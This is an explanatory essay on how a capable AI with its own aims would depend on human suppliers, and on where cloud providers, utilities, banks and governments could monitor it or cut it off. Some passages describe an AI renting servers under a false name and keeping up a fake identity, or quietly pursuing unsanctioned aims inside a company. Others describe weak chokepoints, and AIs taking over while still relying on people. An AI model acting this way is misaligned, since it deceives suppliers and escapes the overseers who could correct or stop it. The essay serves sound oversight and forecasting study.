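# How a capable AI might depend on human institutions before replacing them, and where it could be watched or stopped

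## What a capable AI would still need from people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computers that people build, house, power, pay for and repair. An AI with large aims of its own would at first depend on this work. The transitional phase is the period when an AI can pursue such aims but still needs what people and their institutions supply. This phase matters for AI safety because an AI that lost its suppliers would eventually stop running, and because a supplier may be able to notice what the AI is doing or refuse to serve it. Leverage is the ability to detect or stop an AI's activity by acting on something it needs.

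An AI that plans and writes software as well as any expert would still need people to repair its hardware. Suppose it runs on several thousand servers in a data centre, and the power supply in one of them burns out. Software can handle much of the problem. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that traces a stalled training job to the faulty machine. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. Other programs then drop that server from the job. The engineers estimated that a job spread over 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) would have a failure every 18 minutes, and their method cuts the pause after each one from ten minutes to three. But someone still has to go to the rack and replace the power supply,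 and other people have to make and deliver the new one.

It is hard to say how often a failure needs a technician. *Leto* (2026), a paper on failure recovery, distinguishes failures that a restart on the same hardware fixes from those that need a reset, repair or replacement. A restart was enough for 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, and for 73% in another study of 256 GPUs. The remainder probably includes software bugs as well as broken parts, so neither number gives the share that needs a technician. *ReviveMoE* (2026) provides more direct evidence, citing hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If every such failure were permanent and nobody replaced anything, a fleet would lose between a fifth and nearly half of its hardware in a year. The actual loss would be smaller because some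 machines recover. A failure in equipment that all the servers share can also disable them all at once. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a large AI model, records several power events that made an entire fleet unusable.

Robots may take over some of the work. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that Meta has been testing two-armed robots on network cabling in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025, and is also testing machines that restart servers and reseat components. One Meta worker thought a successful cable-swapping system could remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. So far the robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision, and Meta has conceded internally that they are not equipped for the intensive cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems.

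### The inputs and who supplies them

A capable AI would need people for repairs soonest. It would also need chips and the data centres that hold them, electricity, money, legal standing, human labour, and the materials and spare parts that everything else depends on.

Chips come from very few companies. Nvidia, a California chip designer, has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, according to Fishman's *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds that a small number of firms also dominate further up the supply chain, in chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Most users rent time on chips from cloud companies instead of owning them, and Fishman reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together hold over 70% of that market.

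Electricity comes from regional utilities and power plants, and a large data centre stands out among their customers. Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* (2026) describes a proposed data centre in Queensland, with the AI company Anthropic as its main tenant, that would require new generating capacity equal to a quarter of the state's power.

Money moves through banks, and banks rely on a handful of shared services. The best known is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) report that some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it by 2016. They describe Visa, Mastercard and the large clearing houses as the same kind of intermediary, a company through which others must act.

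Legal standing comes from governments. Generally, only a person or a registered company can own property, sign a contract, open a bank account or sue, and a computer program is neither. To rent servers or hire an electrician, an AI therefore has to act through a person or company, or pretend to be one.

Labour is the easiest input to underestimate, because so little of it happens inside the data centre. An AI data centre employs between 15 and 300 workers, according to Information Age, and even Meta's enormous Hyperion site in Louisiana will offer only about 1,000 permanent jobs, against 7,500 during construction. *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, 2026) reported in December that half of US data-centre technician vacancies had been advertised for over a month, and *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (Killian, 2026) described a shortage of skilled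 workers to build the sites. AI also depends on miners, chip-plant workers, lorry drivers and grid engineers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation between Cotra and Lee, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and says she would like somebody to map the whole chain and count them.

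An AI might make do with less skilled people by telling them what to do. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, imagine workers wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces and following instructions step by step. The instructions could replace some of the workers' expertise, but the AI would still need their physical labour and their willingness to cooperate.

A single country can dominate the refining of an obscure but necessary material. According to Fishman's figures, China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. Spare parts mostly come from the original equipment's manufacturers, so a data centre still depends on its chip suppliers after it has bought the chips.

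### When the dependence would end

The clearest marker for the end of the transitional phase is the arrival of a self-sufficient AI population, which Cotra described in a January 2026 essay. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Without people, the AIs would have to operate robots that maintain the power plants, buildings and chips just to avoid shutting down. To multiply, they might begin by making their own code more efficient so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but those savings would run out. They would then have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build facilities to house them. To keep growing, they would also need substitutes for any resources that ran short.

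Cotra distinguishes between having these abilities and having them deployed. Suppose an AI could run power plants through robots, but people still build and maintain the plants because nobody has handed over the job. If those people vanished, the grid might fail before the AI could build and place the robots it needed. By her definition, the AI would not be self-sufficient, and she sees this as an advantage of the definition. Finding out how dependent an AI is therefore involves checking who does the work in mines, factories and power stations, because testing what a model can do will not reveal this.

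In a later essay on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that every major sector of the economy would still produce nothing without people. Tractors have multiplied what a farmer can grow, for example, but farms still need farmers. She doesn't expect this dependence to end at a clear point. For some years, robots may do most of the work while people do odd jobs, with nobody sure whether the AIs could manage without them.

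### Three situations

An AI could depend on people without being under their control. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. Whether a supplier could do anything useful depends a good deal on how the AI came to be running, as the example of the burnt-out power supply helps show.

An AI might be running outside anyone's authority, for example on servers it rents under a false name. The cloud company's technician replaces the power supply without knowing who the customer is. But the AI has to keep paying and maintain its false identity with the cloud company, the bank and anyone it hires. Any of them could become suspicious and end the arrangement, and none has a reason to protect it.

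An AI might instead be working inside a company and quietly pursuing aims that the company did not give it. It would not need to deceive suppliers, because the company pays the electricity bill and employs the technician. Everything would look normal from outside, since only the purpose of some of the computation would be unusual. The company's own employees are best placed to notice. Outside suppliers could cut the company off, but someone would need to tell them why. Oversight is harder when one firm fills several roles. Google, for example, develops AI models, designs its own AI chips and sells cloud computing.

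People might instead lawfully put AIs in charge. The extreme case is a machine corporation, a company run by AI with no human in real control. If the AI ordered a repair, a technician who refused would be disobeying a legitimate employer. Suppliers could still stop serving the company, but it would have broken no rules, so a government that wanted to intervene might have to change the law first.

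### Seeing and cutting off

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this kind of leverage between states weaponized interdependence. They argue that economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A bank, for example, gains most by joining the payment network that other banks already use, so large networks grow larger. Nobody designs the hubs as instruments of power, but once they exist, members lose a lot by leaving, and whoever has authority over a hub can use it in two ways.

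Farrell and Newman call one of these the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could observe every inmate, because the hub reveals what passes through it. The other is the chokepoint effect, the power to deny access. Applied to AI, they correspond to monitoring and intervention. A cloud company can monitor its customers if it keeps records of their computing, and it can intervene if it is able to close their accounts. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says cloud providers can do both, monitoring as record keepers and verifiers and intervening as enforcers.

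The power to monitor a network does not always come with the power to exclude others from it. For each, a state needs jurisdiction over the network's hub and laws that allow that use. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both read the traffic and exclude a country when they agreed. With internet communications, American law let the government make companies hand over information but gave it no way to demand that other states be cut off. With AI, a government could easily have good records of who is using large amounts of computing but no legal power to stop them.

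The theory does not carry over perfectly to AI, because it deals with states coercing other states, which can be identified, threatened and bargained with, unlike an AI hiding behind a false name. Farrell and Newman also exclude ordinary commodities with many sellers, where there is no hub to control. And no single government controls all the hubs. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), they describe a world in which other powers can use their own chokepoints against the United States. An AI refused in one country might be able to buy what it needs in another.

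### Six tests for a chokepoint

A chokepoint, in the broad sense used here, is a place in a supply chain or network where few suppliers serve many users, so a supplier can watch the users or cut them off. The suppliers' leverage over an AI depends on how few of them there are, how easily the AI can replace them, how visible its use is, how fast they can cut it off, how much that would harm everyone else, and how long the AI will need them.

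Fishman, a former US sanctions official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that a country needs a near-monopoly to coerce others, and that leading the market is not enough. The dollar is used in almost 90% of foreign-exchange transactions, and financial sanctions that exploit it are powerful. But the United States buys only about 13% of the world's imports, which helps explain why its tariffs have often failed to coerce anyone.

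Even a dominant supplier has little leverage if others can quickly replace it. In early 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and when China restricted exports, the shelves emptied. Within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. A rare-earth mine, by contrast, typically takes nine years to reach production. Those are the times people need, and an AI good at engineering might shorten them.

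How easily people could notice an AI's use of computing depends heavily on scale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes large-scale computing as detectable because it often takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity in one place. A few rented servers are harder to detect, and a technician who installs a new power supply in one learns nothing about the program it will run.

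How quickly a cutoff takes effect varies greatly between inputs. Cutting the electricity stops a data centre at once, or when its backup power runs out. Ending chip sales leaves installed chips working, and at IBM's failure rates most would still be working a year later. Slow pressure also gives the target time to find other suppliers, which is why Fishman advises against tightening sanctions step by step.

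Harm to bystanders may also determine whether anyone dares to cut off a service that an AI depends on. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024, while researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30% of the supply of just one of these metals would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. China's threat to restrict exports is credible because it would lose far less than the US. With AI, the imbalance could instead discourage action. Closing a cloud region to stop one program would also stop the hospitals and shops that use it, and their owners would object.

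Finally, people would have leverage over an AI only for as long as it needed what they supply. Some inputs would stay necessary longer than others, since an AI might be able to write its own maintenance software long before it could do without miners. Using leverage can also make it end sooner. After the United States imposed financial sanctions on Russia in 2014, China built its own payment system, which now has roughly 1,700 participating institutions.

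People disagree about how long this dependence will last and how useful that time will be. Cotra thinks the dependence could be brief, and that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee expects AIs to need people for decades, because robots are expensive to make reliable and much practical knowledge has never been written down. The writer Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, argues that AIs no more capable than humans could outnumber humans and control more resources, so people could lose control while the AIs still needed their help. Supporters of legal rights for AIs propose letting them own property and make contracts, so that they would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them.

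## The case that AIs could soon do without people

The argument that the transitional phase will be short starts with machines that build more machines. Factories today need workers, and no factory can make more workers, so physical output grows slowly. If AI-run robots could do the workers' jobs, they could also build the next robots, along with the mines and power plants that robots need. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is named for the rapid growth that would follow. They call the paper a rough research note and are not very confident in its conclusions, but they show how they arrived at each number.

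Davidson and Hadshar expect this growth to start later than growth in AI software and to be slower. An AI can learn office work from existing documents, but somebody has to pay to collect data on physical work. Software also improves faster. By their figures, AI algorithms become twice as efficient every year or less, and robot technology every one to four years. A company could also run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it had trained one, but it would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even if it already had a perfect one. The transitional phase falls in the gap between the growth in software and the later growth in physical production.

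### Three stages

In the first stage, AIs watch human workers through cameras and direct them. This doesn't require better robots, so it could begin early. Forethought estimates that it could raise physical output about tenfold through three gains. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good instructions might double a typical worker's output. The best-run firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and AI managers might close that gap. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might move into manual work and double the number of manual workers. These gains multiply to twelve, which Forethought rounds down to ten.

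Commenters on the LessWrong forum disagreed about this stage of *The Industrial Explosion*. One pointed out that metal and chemical plants already run around the clock, so better instructions would add little. The same reader thought doubling the manual workforce was implausible because manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide. Another saw little point in AI-directed labour, because nobody acquires muscle memory from instructions, and thought an AI would do better to adapt old machinery. Others thought the estimate was too low because it compares workers within one rich country, and AI might do far more for a badly run factory in a poor one. A co-author of the paper agreed that its numbers fit the United States best, and was unsure whether instructions alone could bring ordinary workers up to the level of the best. The co-author added that the gain would take years to arrive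 and would be limited by the number of people available to direct.

The transitional phase could be short even if the tenfold figure is wrong. A drop in the value of human expertise would matter more, because an unskilled worker who refuses an order is far easier to replace than a chip engineer who does. People's leverage could therefore shrink well before AIs stopped needing them.

In the second stage, robots would gradually take over the physical work. Some factories would make motors and others would make the machines that make motors, so the robots and factories could together reproduce the whole system without any robot having to build a copy of itself. People would keep doing the tasks at which they were still much better, until robots overtook them. The transitional phase would end at some point in this stage, once the machines could do every remaining task well enough to keep going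 without people.

The third stage is nanotechnology, which Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls atomically precise manufacturing. Microscopic machines would build things from the bottom up. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area for their weight and can absorb materials faster. Davidson and Hadshar expect small machines to reproduce faster too. If the stages came in this order, AIs would no longer need people by the time they reached this one.

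### How fast robots could double

The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in about six years. Forethought estimates how quickly robots could double their own number by calculating how long today's factories would take to produce new equipment worth as much as the factories themselves. In 2022, US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value (the note prints billions, evidently by mistake). If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital stock would double in about two years.

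Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure and arrive at a doubling time of a year or less. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, which is very roughly half the total. But automated factories could run day and night, and excellent AI management might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

Their other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and was twice as productive per hour as an average worker, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for another robot in five months. They lengthen this estimate to between one and two years, because doubling the robot population in five months would require putting up new factories in weeks, at enormous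 expense. They then shorten it, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost today. The result is also about a year, though they trust it less than the first method.

Both methods assume that AI can already control a robot as well as people control their bodies, so they don't estimate when the doubling would begin. Their estimates of how long the first doubling would take also differ slightly between the main text, which gives about a year, and the appendix, which concludes with "a few years" after noting that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high.

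More detailed data give a similar result. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, replaced the workers in the tables with robots and chips and assumed no new technology. He then used a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which this economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. In this model, output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time. Making the robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changed the rate, because they are a small part of what the economy produces.

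This is only partly independent support. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their first method, and all these calculations assume that AI can fully automate the economy. But Binder's tables answer one possible objection, that a single ratio for all of manufacturing might hide an industry whose slow growth holds back the others.

An economy could also grow fast while still depending on people. Binder considers one in which people still have to do one task in twenty. Workers released from the other nineteen could take on that task, so output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That is about 4.3 doublings, or a little over four years of growth at one doubling a year. Throughout that time, the machines would still stop if the people left.

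Energy may limit the early doublings. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another, so a factory running on today's panels couldn't double faster than about once a year. Another reader replied that this limit comes from current panels, not physics, since duckweed also lives on sunlight and doubles in days. That reply applies more to the later doublings than to the first few. Binder estimates that, at today's costs, an economy without fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every year.

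Mines are also slow to open. One reader cited more than a decade for exploration and feasibility studies, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. An author replied that a three-year delay doesn't mean a three-year doubling time. If robots double every year, they can open eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. This works for construction if somebody has already found enough deposits. Binder adds that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even much higher costs would barely slow growth, though paying more for a mine doesn't necessarily make it open sooner.

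### Why growth might speed up

In many industries, costs fall by a fairly steady proportion each time total production doubles, a pattern economists call an experience curve. Forethought collected estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve costs: about three for the economy as a whole, between one and ten for chemicals, and only 0.2 for computer chips, a famous exception. For robots, Forethought guesses between one and five. When robots cost half as much, the same effort builds twice as many, so the time it takes to double their number also halves.

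The paper uses animals to estimate how fast robots could multiply. Fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it proposes days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for machines. It then checks whether robots could reach that speed before the Earth ran out of room for them. Using 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, at 100 watts per robot, would power 100 trillion humanoids, about a billion times as many as people have built so far. Extending the experience curves that far gives final doubling times of a few days on cautious assumptions and a few hours on moderate ones. The most aggressive assumptions give less than a second, which suggests that experience curves are unreliable over a billionfold increase.

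One reader thought the whole essay was too slow and underrated superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The reader saw no reason why evolution should have found the fastest possible way to reproduce. An author agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term, but said that fruit flies can't rebuild an economy, however quickly they multiply. The essay also assumes AIs that only match the best humans. Another reader argued that superintelligent AIs would learn more from every robot they built, so costs would fall along a steeper curve. The author expected a single jump followed by the usual curve, but later allowed that the curve might be steeper. For the transitional phase, the first ten or so doublings matter much more than the final speed, because AIs would probably be self-sufficient long before they reached it.

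### From doubling times to years

To turn a doubling time into a forecast, one also needs a starting point and a target:

time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ start)

Suppose the world makes 10,000 robots a year that can do a human worker's job, and that AIs could do without people once it made 100 million a year. Output would have to grow 10,000-fold, which is about 13.3 doublings (log₂ 10,000). That would take about 13 years at one doubling a year, or under 7 years at two.

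| How quickly annual output doubles | Years from 10,000 to 100 million robots a year |
|---|---|
| Every six months | 6.6 |
| Every year | 13.3 |
| Every two years | 27 |
| Every five years | 66 |
| Every year at first, then twice as fast after every three doublings | 5.7 |

The result depends mainly on the doubling time, because a mistake about it changes the answer in direct proportion. A tenfold mistake about the target matters less. If 10 million robots a year were enough, the world would need 3.3 fewer doublings, which changes the answer by just a quarter. Doubling every year isn't quite enough for a transitional phase of less than ten years, so growth has to speed up or start from a larger base. The count also starts only when the 10,000 robots are good enough to replace workers, and Timothy Lee doubts that today's are anywhere close.

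The yearly doubling also depends on the share of output that the economy reinvests. *The Industrial Explosion* implicitly assumes 100%, as one of its authors acknowledged in a reply to a reader. People now reinvest about 20% and consume the rest. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long, and the example would take 66 years instead of 13.

Binder answers that people invest so little today because extra factories would have no workers to staff them. Robots would remove that limit, he argues, and companies and countries that consumed most of their output would fall behind those that reinvested it. He calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. The argument is reasonable, but at that rate the example still takes 22 years unless the technology improves. Steady growth at Binder's rate is therefore not enough to support the case for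 a short phase.

Robot production could grow much faster than the economy as a whole. For the first few years, robot makers could take over existing factories, machine tools and construction crews instead of waiting for the economy to produce more of them. In Binder's model of this kind of build-out, total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. But robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

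### What robot makers could produce

Data from the robot industry make this look possible, if somewhat optimistic. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They give that trend little weight because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Robotic arms have done useful factory work for decades, and manufacturers sell about 570,000 of them a year, but sales double only every eight years.

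Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and manufacturers face almost unlimited demand as a result. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Manufacturers would also run short of precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every reducer of the scarcest kinds went into humanoids, current supply would be enough to build about 500,000 robots a year.

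Allowing for both limits, they think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. Past surges in demand, including wartime ones, suggest a higher range of 10 to 30 million.

The plausible range of 5 to 10 million implies that output would double roughly every seven months from 2025. Reaching 100 million a year would take another 3.3 to 4.3 doublings, so at one doubling a year it would happen in 2034 or 2035. This fits a ten-year forecast, but it depends on robots becoming generally useful by the end of 2027, which Denain and Rivière assume for the exercise and do not predict. They also assume that people run the expansion, and they leave out robots building robots. Growth could be faster once many capable robots were at work.

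### Why companies would automate their own suppliers

Faster robot production wouldn't make AIs self-sufficient unless somebody put the robots to work in chip plants, mines and power stations. Cotra argues that companies would do this for profit. Once AIs could handle every part of their own production, she expects AI companies, chip plants and the makers of chip-making equipment to race to automate so they can produce more at lower cost. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. The industry is not heavily regulated, its companies adopt new technology readily, and an AI company with a slow supplier could take over the supplier's work. If the necessary abilities arrive gradually, earlier AI systems will already have automated much of the supply chain, and companies can replace them with newer ones.

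Cotra and Lee discuss the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand Cotra expects, so anyone who could build and run more chip plants would make a lot of money. Lee replies that expertise that is hard to write down may be what holds chip production back. Cotra responds that this gives companies a reason to train AIs on the experts' work, and that a sufficiently capable AI could also work things out from textbooks and trial and error.

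The interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that the profit motive for automation is weaker further up the supply chain. A chip plant is valuable enough to justify automating a very specialised job, but thousands of obscure suppliers are not. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would solve this problem. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time because companies trained them on a very broad range of text, and she expects robots to learn physical jobs in a similar way. She thinks poor control limits the usefulness of today's humanoid robots more than poor bodies do, and that better AI would fix the control.

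Much of her forecast depends on whether robots can learn physical work as broadly as language models learned writing. If they can, a company could automate an obscure supplier about as easily as a chip plant. If each job needs its own engineering project, companies will automate the profitable ones and keep people for the rest. AIs would then still depend on people, no matter how automated the chip plants became.

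In January 2026, Cotra forecast that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years, or by early 2036. She thinks it might arrive within five. Her reasons are that companies are already trying to automate physical work and software at the same time, and that she expects AIs to become much more intelligent.

Later in the year, in Planned Obsolescence, she described three thresholds along the path. A sector reaches adequacy when machines could produce something without people, however badly. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow the sector more than losing all the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner can now only make the computer play worse. She applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chips, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AIs.

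Her final milestone, supremacy in AI production, is far more demanding than self-sufficiency. Machines would need such a wide range of skills that they would also outdo people at practically any physical task with a measurable result, such as mining ore or launching something into space. Human help would only slow them down. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would learn physical skills from much less data, so most of the remaining work would be building and deploying enough robots.

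Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production, meaning she thinks each date is as likely to be too early as too late. A sector can't reach parity before adequacy, because until it reaches adequacy, removing the people stops all output. Her dates suggest she thinks AIs could probably keep at least some of their own production going by 2032, well before the end of her ten-year window. The Redwood author's own medians are early 2031 for research and late 2034 for a broader version of production parity that includes winning wars.

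Cotra's dates leave about two and a half years between AIs taking the larger part in research and taking the larger part in production, and the Redwood author's leave nearly four. The likely gap is shorter. Each milestone has some chance of arriving very late, and the Redwood author explains that this makes the gap between the median dates longer than the typical wait between the two milestones.

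Other forecasters have also moved their dates closer. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median forecast for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. His forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work moved about a year and a half closer, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than he expected. Events were moving at roughly 65% of the pace of *AI 2027*, a scenario his group published in 2025. These forecasts mostly concern when the transitional phase will start. They affect its length only if better AI also speeds up robotics, as Cotra expects.

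### Skipping the robots

Some people think a superintelligent AI could avoid most of this industrial work by developing new biological or molecular technology. The best-known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that such an AI would probably kill everyone. Living cells already copy themselves from common materials, so very small self-copying machines are possible. If a superintelligence could design useful ones, it might need people only to help make the first of them.

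Several readers of *The Industrial Explosion* made similar arguments. One suspected that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology with one laboratory in a few days, which would make the analysis of robot factories mostly irrelevant. Another imagined insect-sized organisms that multiply quickly and then merge into large working bodies. Going from a thousand one-milligram organisms to ten billion 100-kilogram bodies would multiply the total mass by 10¹⁵, which takes about 50 doublings, or 100 days if each doubling takes two days.

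The arithmetic is correct, but the design may not be possible. An author replied that metamorphosis changes a single organism rather than combining millions, that larger and more complex organisms take longer to reproduce, and that such creatures might not be able to follow an AI's instructions. The author accepted, however, that AIs might skip the robot stage and go straight to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology.

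Even microscopic machines would need energy and materials. One reader argued that microbes multiply so quickly because they consume compounds that other organisms have already made, using about 1 megajoule of energy per kilogram. Extracting and refining materials from rock takes closer to 100. The author again mentioned duckweed, which makes its own food and still doubles in days. But duckweed builds itself from air, water and dissolved salts, while today's AIs run on silicon chips. They would still need chip plants, or people to run them, until the new technology could replace the chips as well. Cotra thinks this could eventually happen, with AIs running inside microscopic machines that resemble bacteria.

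The main objection to this case is that experiments take time. An AI might design a new organism in seconds, but someone still has to grow it and see what it does, and quicker thinking doesn't make cells grow faster. Forethought suggests that some technologies may not speed up until after the industrial explosion has begun, because researchers will lack the equipment to run enough experiments before then.

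People who expect rapid progress reply that better theory reduces the number of experiments needed. Modern engineers, for example, can build a working rope bridge at the first attempt, where earlier builders might have failed many times first. They also argue that simulations could replace some tests, although accurate ones might require more computing power than exists, and AIs would need industry to build it. Finally, a beaker full of simple self-copying machines might run a billion experiments at once, but only after the first such machine works, and getting that far may be the slowest part.

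Nobody has good evidence about how quickly a superintelligence could do this. Cotra, in conversation with Lee, says it is hard to justify giving this route a very low probability, while Lee thinks it might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Cotra imagines AIs in a data centre directing people and robots in biology laboratories. Until that research succeeded, the AIs would still need the laboratories' staff and suppliers, and the technicians who kept the data centre running.

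## The case that AIs will need people for decades

Timothy Lee expects AIs to need those technicians and suppliers for much longer than Cotra does. When they compared forecasts, he gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never arrives at 10 or 20%. He based these numbers on his years of reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, not on a calculation. That reporting convinced him that machines in the physical world take longer to spread than people expect.

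Lee doesn't think intelligence will be the main obstacle. He wrote earlier that he wouldn't be surprised if AIs were clever enough within ten years but had too few bodies to work with. If he is right, the transitional phase could start soon and last for decades.

He expects the world to need only 10 to 20 years to build 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots once somebody has a working prototype with all the abilities of a human worker. That is close to the 13 years it would take if output doubled every year. If the prototype appeared in 2027, his estimate would put the robots in place between 2037 and 2047. But his median date is around 2076, so he must expect either that the prototype is decades away or that some human jobs will remain long after robots are common, and he gives reasons for both.

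### Hands and repairs

Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, Lee says, because it is mostly physics. Picking something up without crushing it is harder, because the robot has to apply exactly the right force. Human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and he doesn't think any humanoid on sale comes close.

Clara Collier, the interviewer, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so nobody can collect the data to train them on. Collier also gave the usual reply, that self-driving cars use radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) to make up for cameras that are worse than the human eye. A robot's fingers might combine pressure sensors with infrared in the same way.

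Cotra suspects that robots' bodies are better than the systems that control them, and would like to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If someone could, the obstacle is cost, which tends to fall as production grows. Otherwise, someone still has to discover how to build one, and growth models can't predict when that will happen. Lee thinks good hands may not be essential, because if robots were cheap and reliable but clumsy, people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

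Reliability worries him as much as dexterity. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He imagines a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. Forethought's hypothetical robot, which costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, would pay for itself in five months. If it broke down every week and each repair cost $2,000, that would take about nine months. At $5,000 a repair, the repairs would cost more than the work was worth, and the robot would never pay for itself.

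Repairs also need workers. If each repair took a technician a full day, a technician could look after five such robots, and a million robots would need 200,000 technicians. Robots could eventually repair each other, but that delicate work requires better hands. Lee adds that a cut finger heals, and nobody knows how to make anything similar from steel and plastic. He compares this to flight, where aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Cotra replies that AIs might use biological technology instead.

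### The last 1% of a job

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. For most tasks, a simple robot fixed to the factory floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, as long as somebody puts a box of parts next to it. The company can then expand by adding more robots and more people to tend them.

The remaining work may be spread over a very large area. Lee's examples include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. If AIs need a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Suppose 10,000 machines each need a person for 1% of the time, or about five minutes in an eight-hour shift. If all the machines were in one building, 100 people could look after them. If each were at its own remote site, they would need 10,000 people, who would spend nearly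 all of their shifts waiting.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn these jobs too, by trial and error if necessary. This is convincing for connecting a cable, where a failed attempt does little harm, but less so for work on a high-voltage line, where a mistake could destroy the robot and cut off the power.

### Thousands of people or tens of millions

Cotra asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled people could sustain an AI population by following its instructions. Lee thought AIs could run a society this way a decade or more before they became self-sufficient, if people were willing, though he hoped they wouldn't be. But he thought the AIs would need tens of millions of people. If there were only a thousand jobs to fill, he pointed out, the AIs could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

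Cotra then explained that she was imagining millions of robots, with thousands of people doing the remaining work, much as a few workers still move things in an almost fully automated factory. Lee still thought thousands were too few, but he had become less sure of his own number and said it might be millions or even hundreds of millions.

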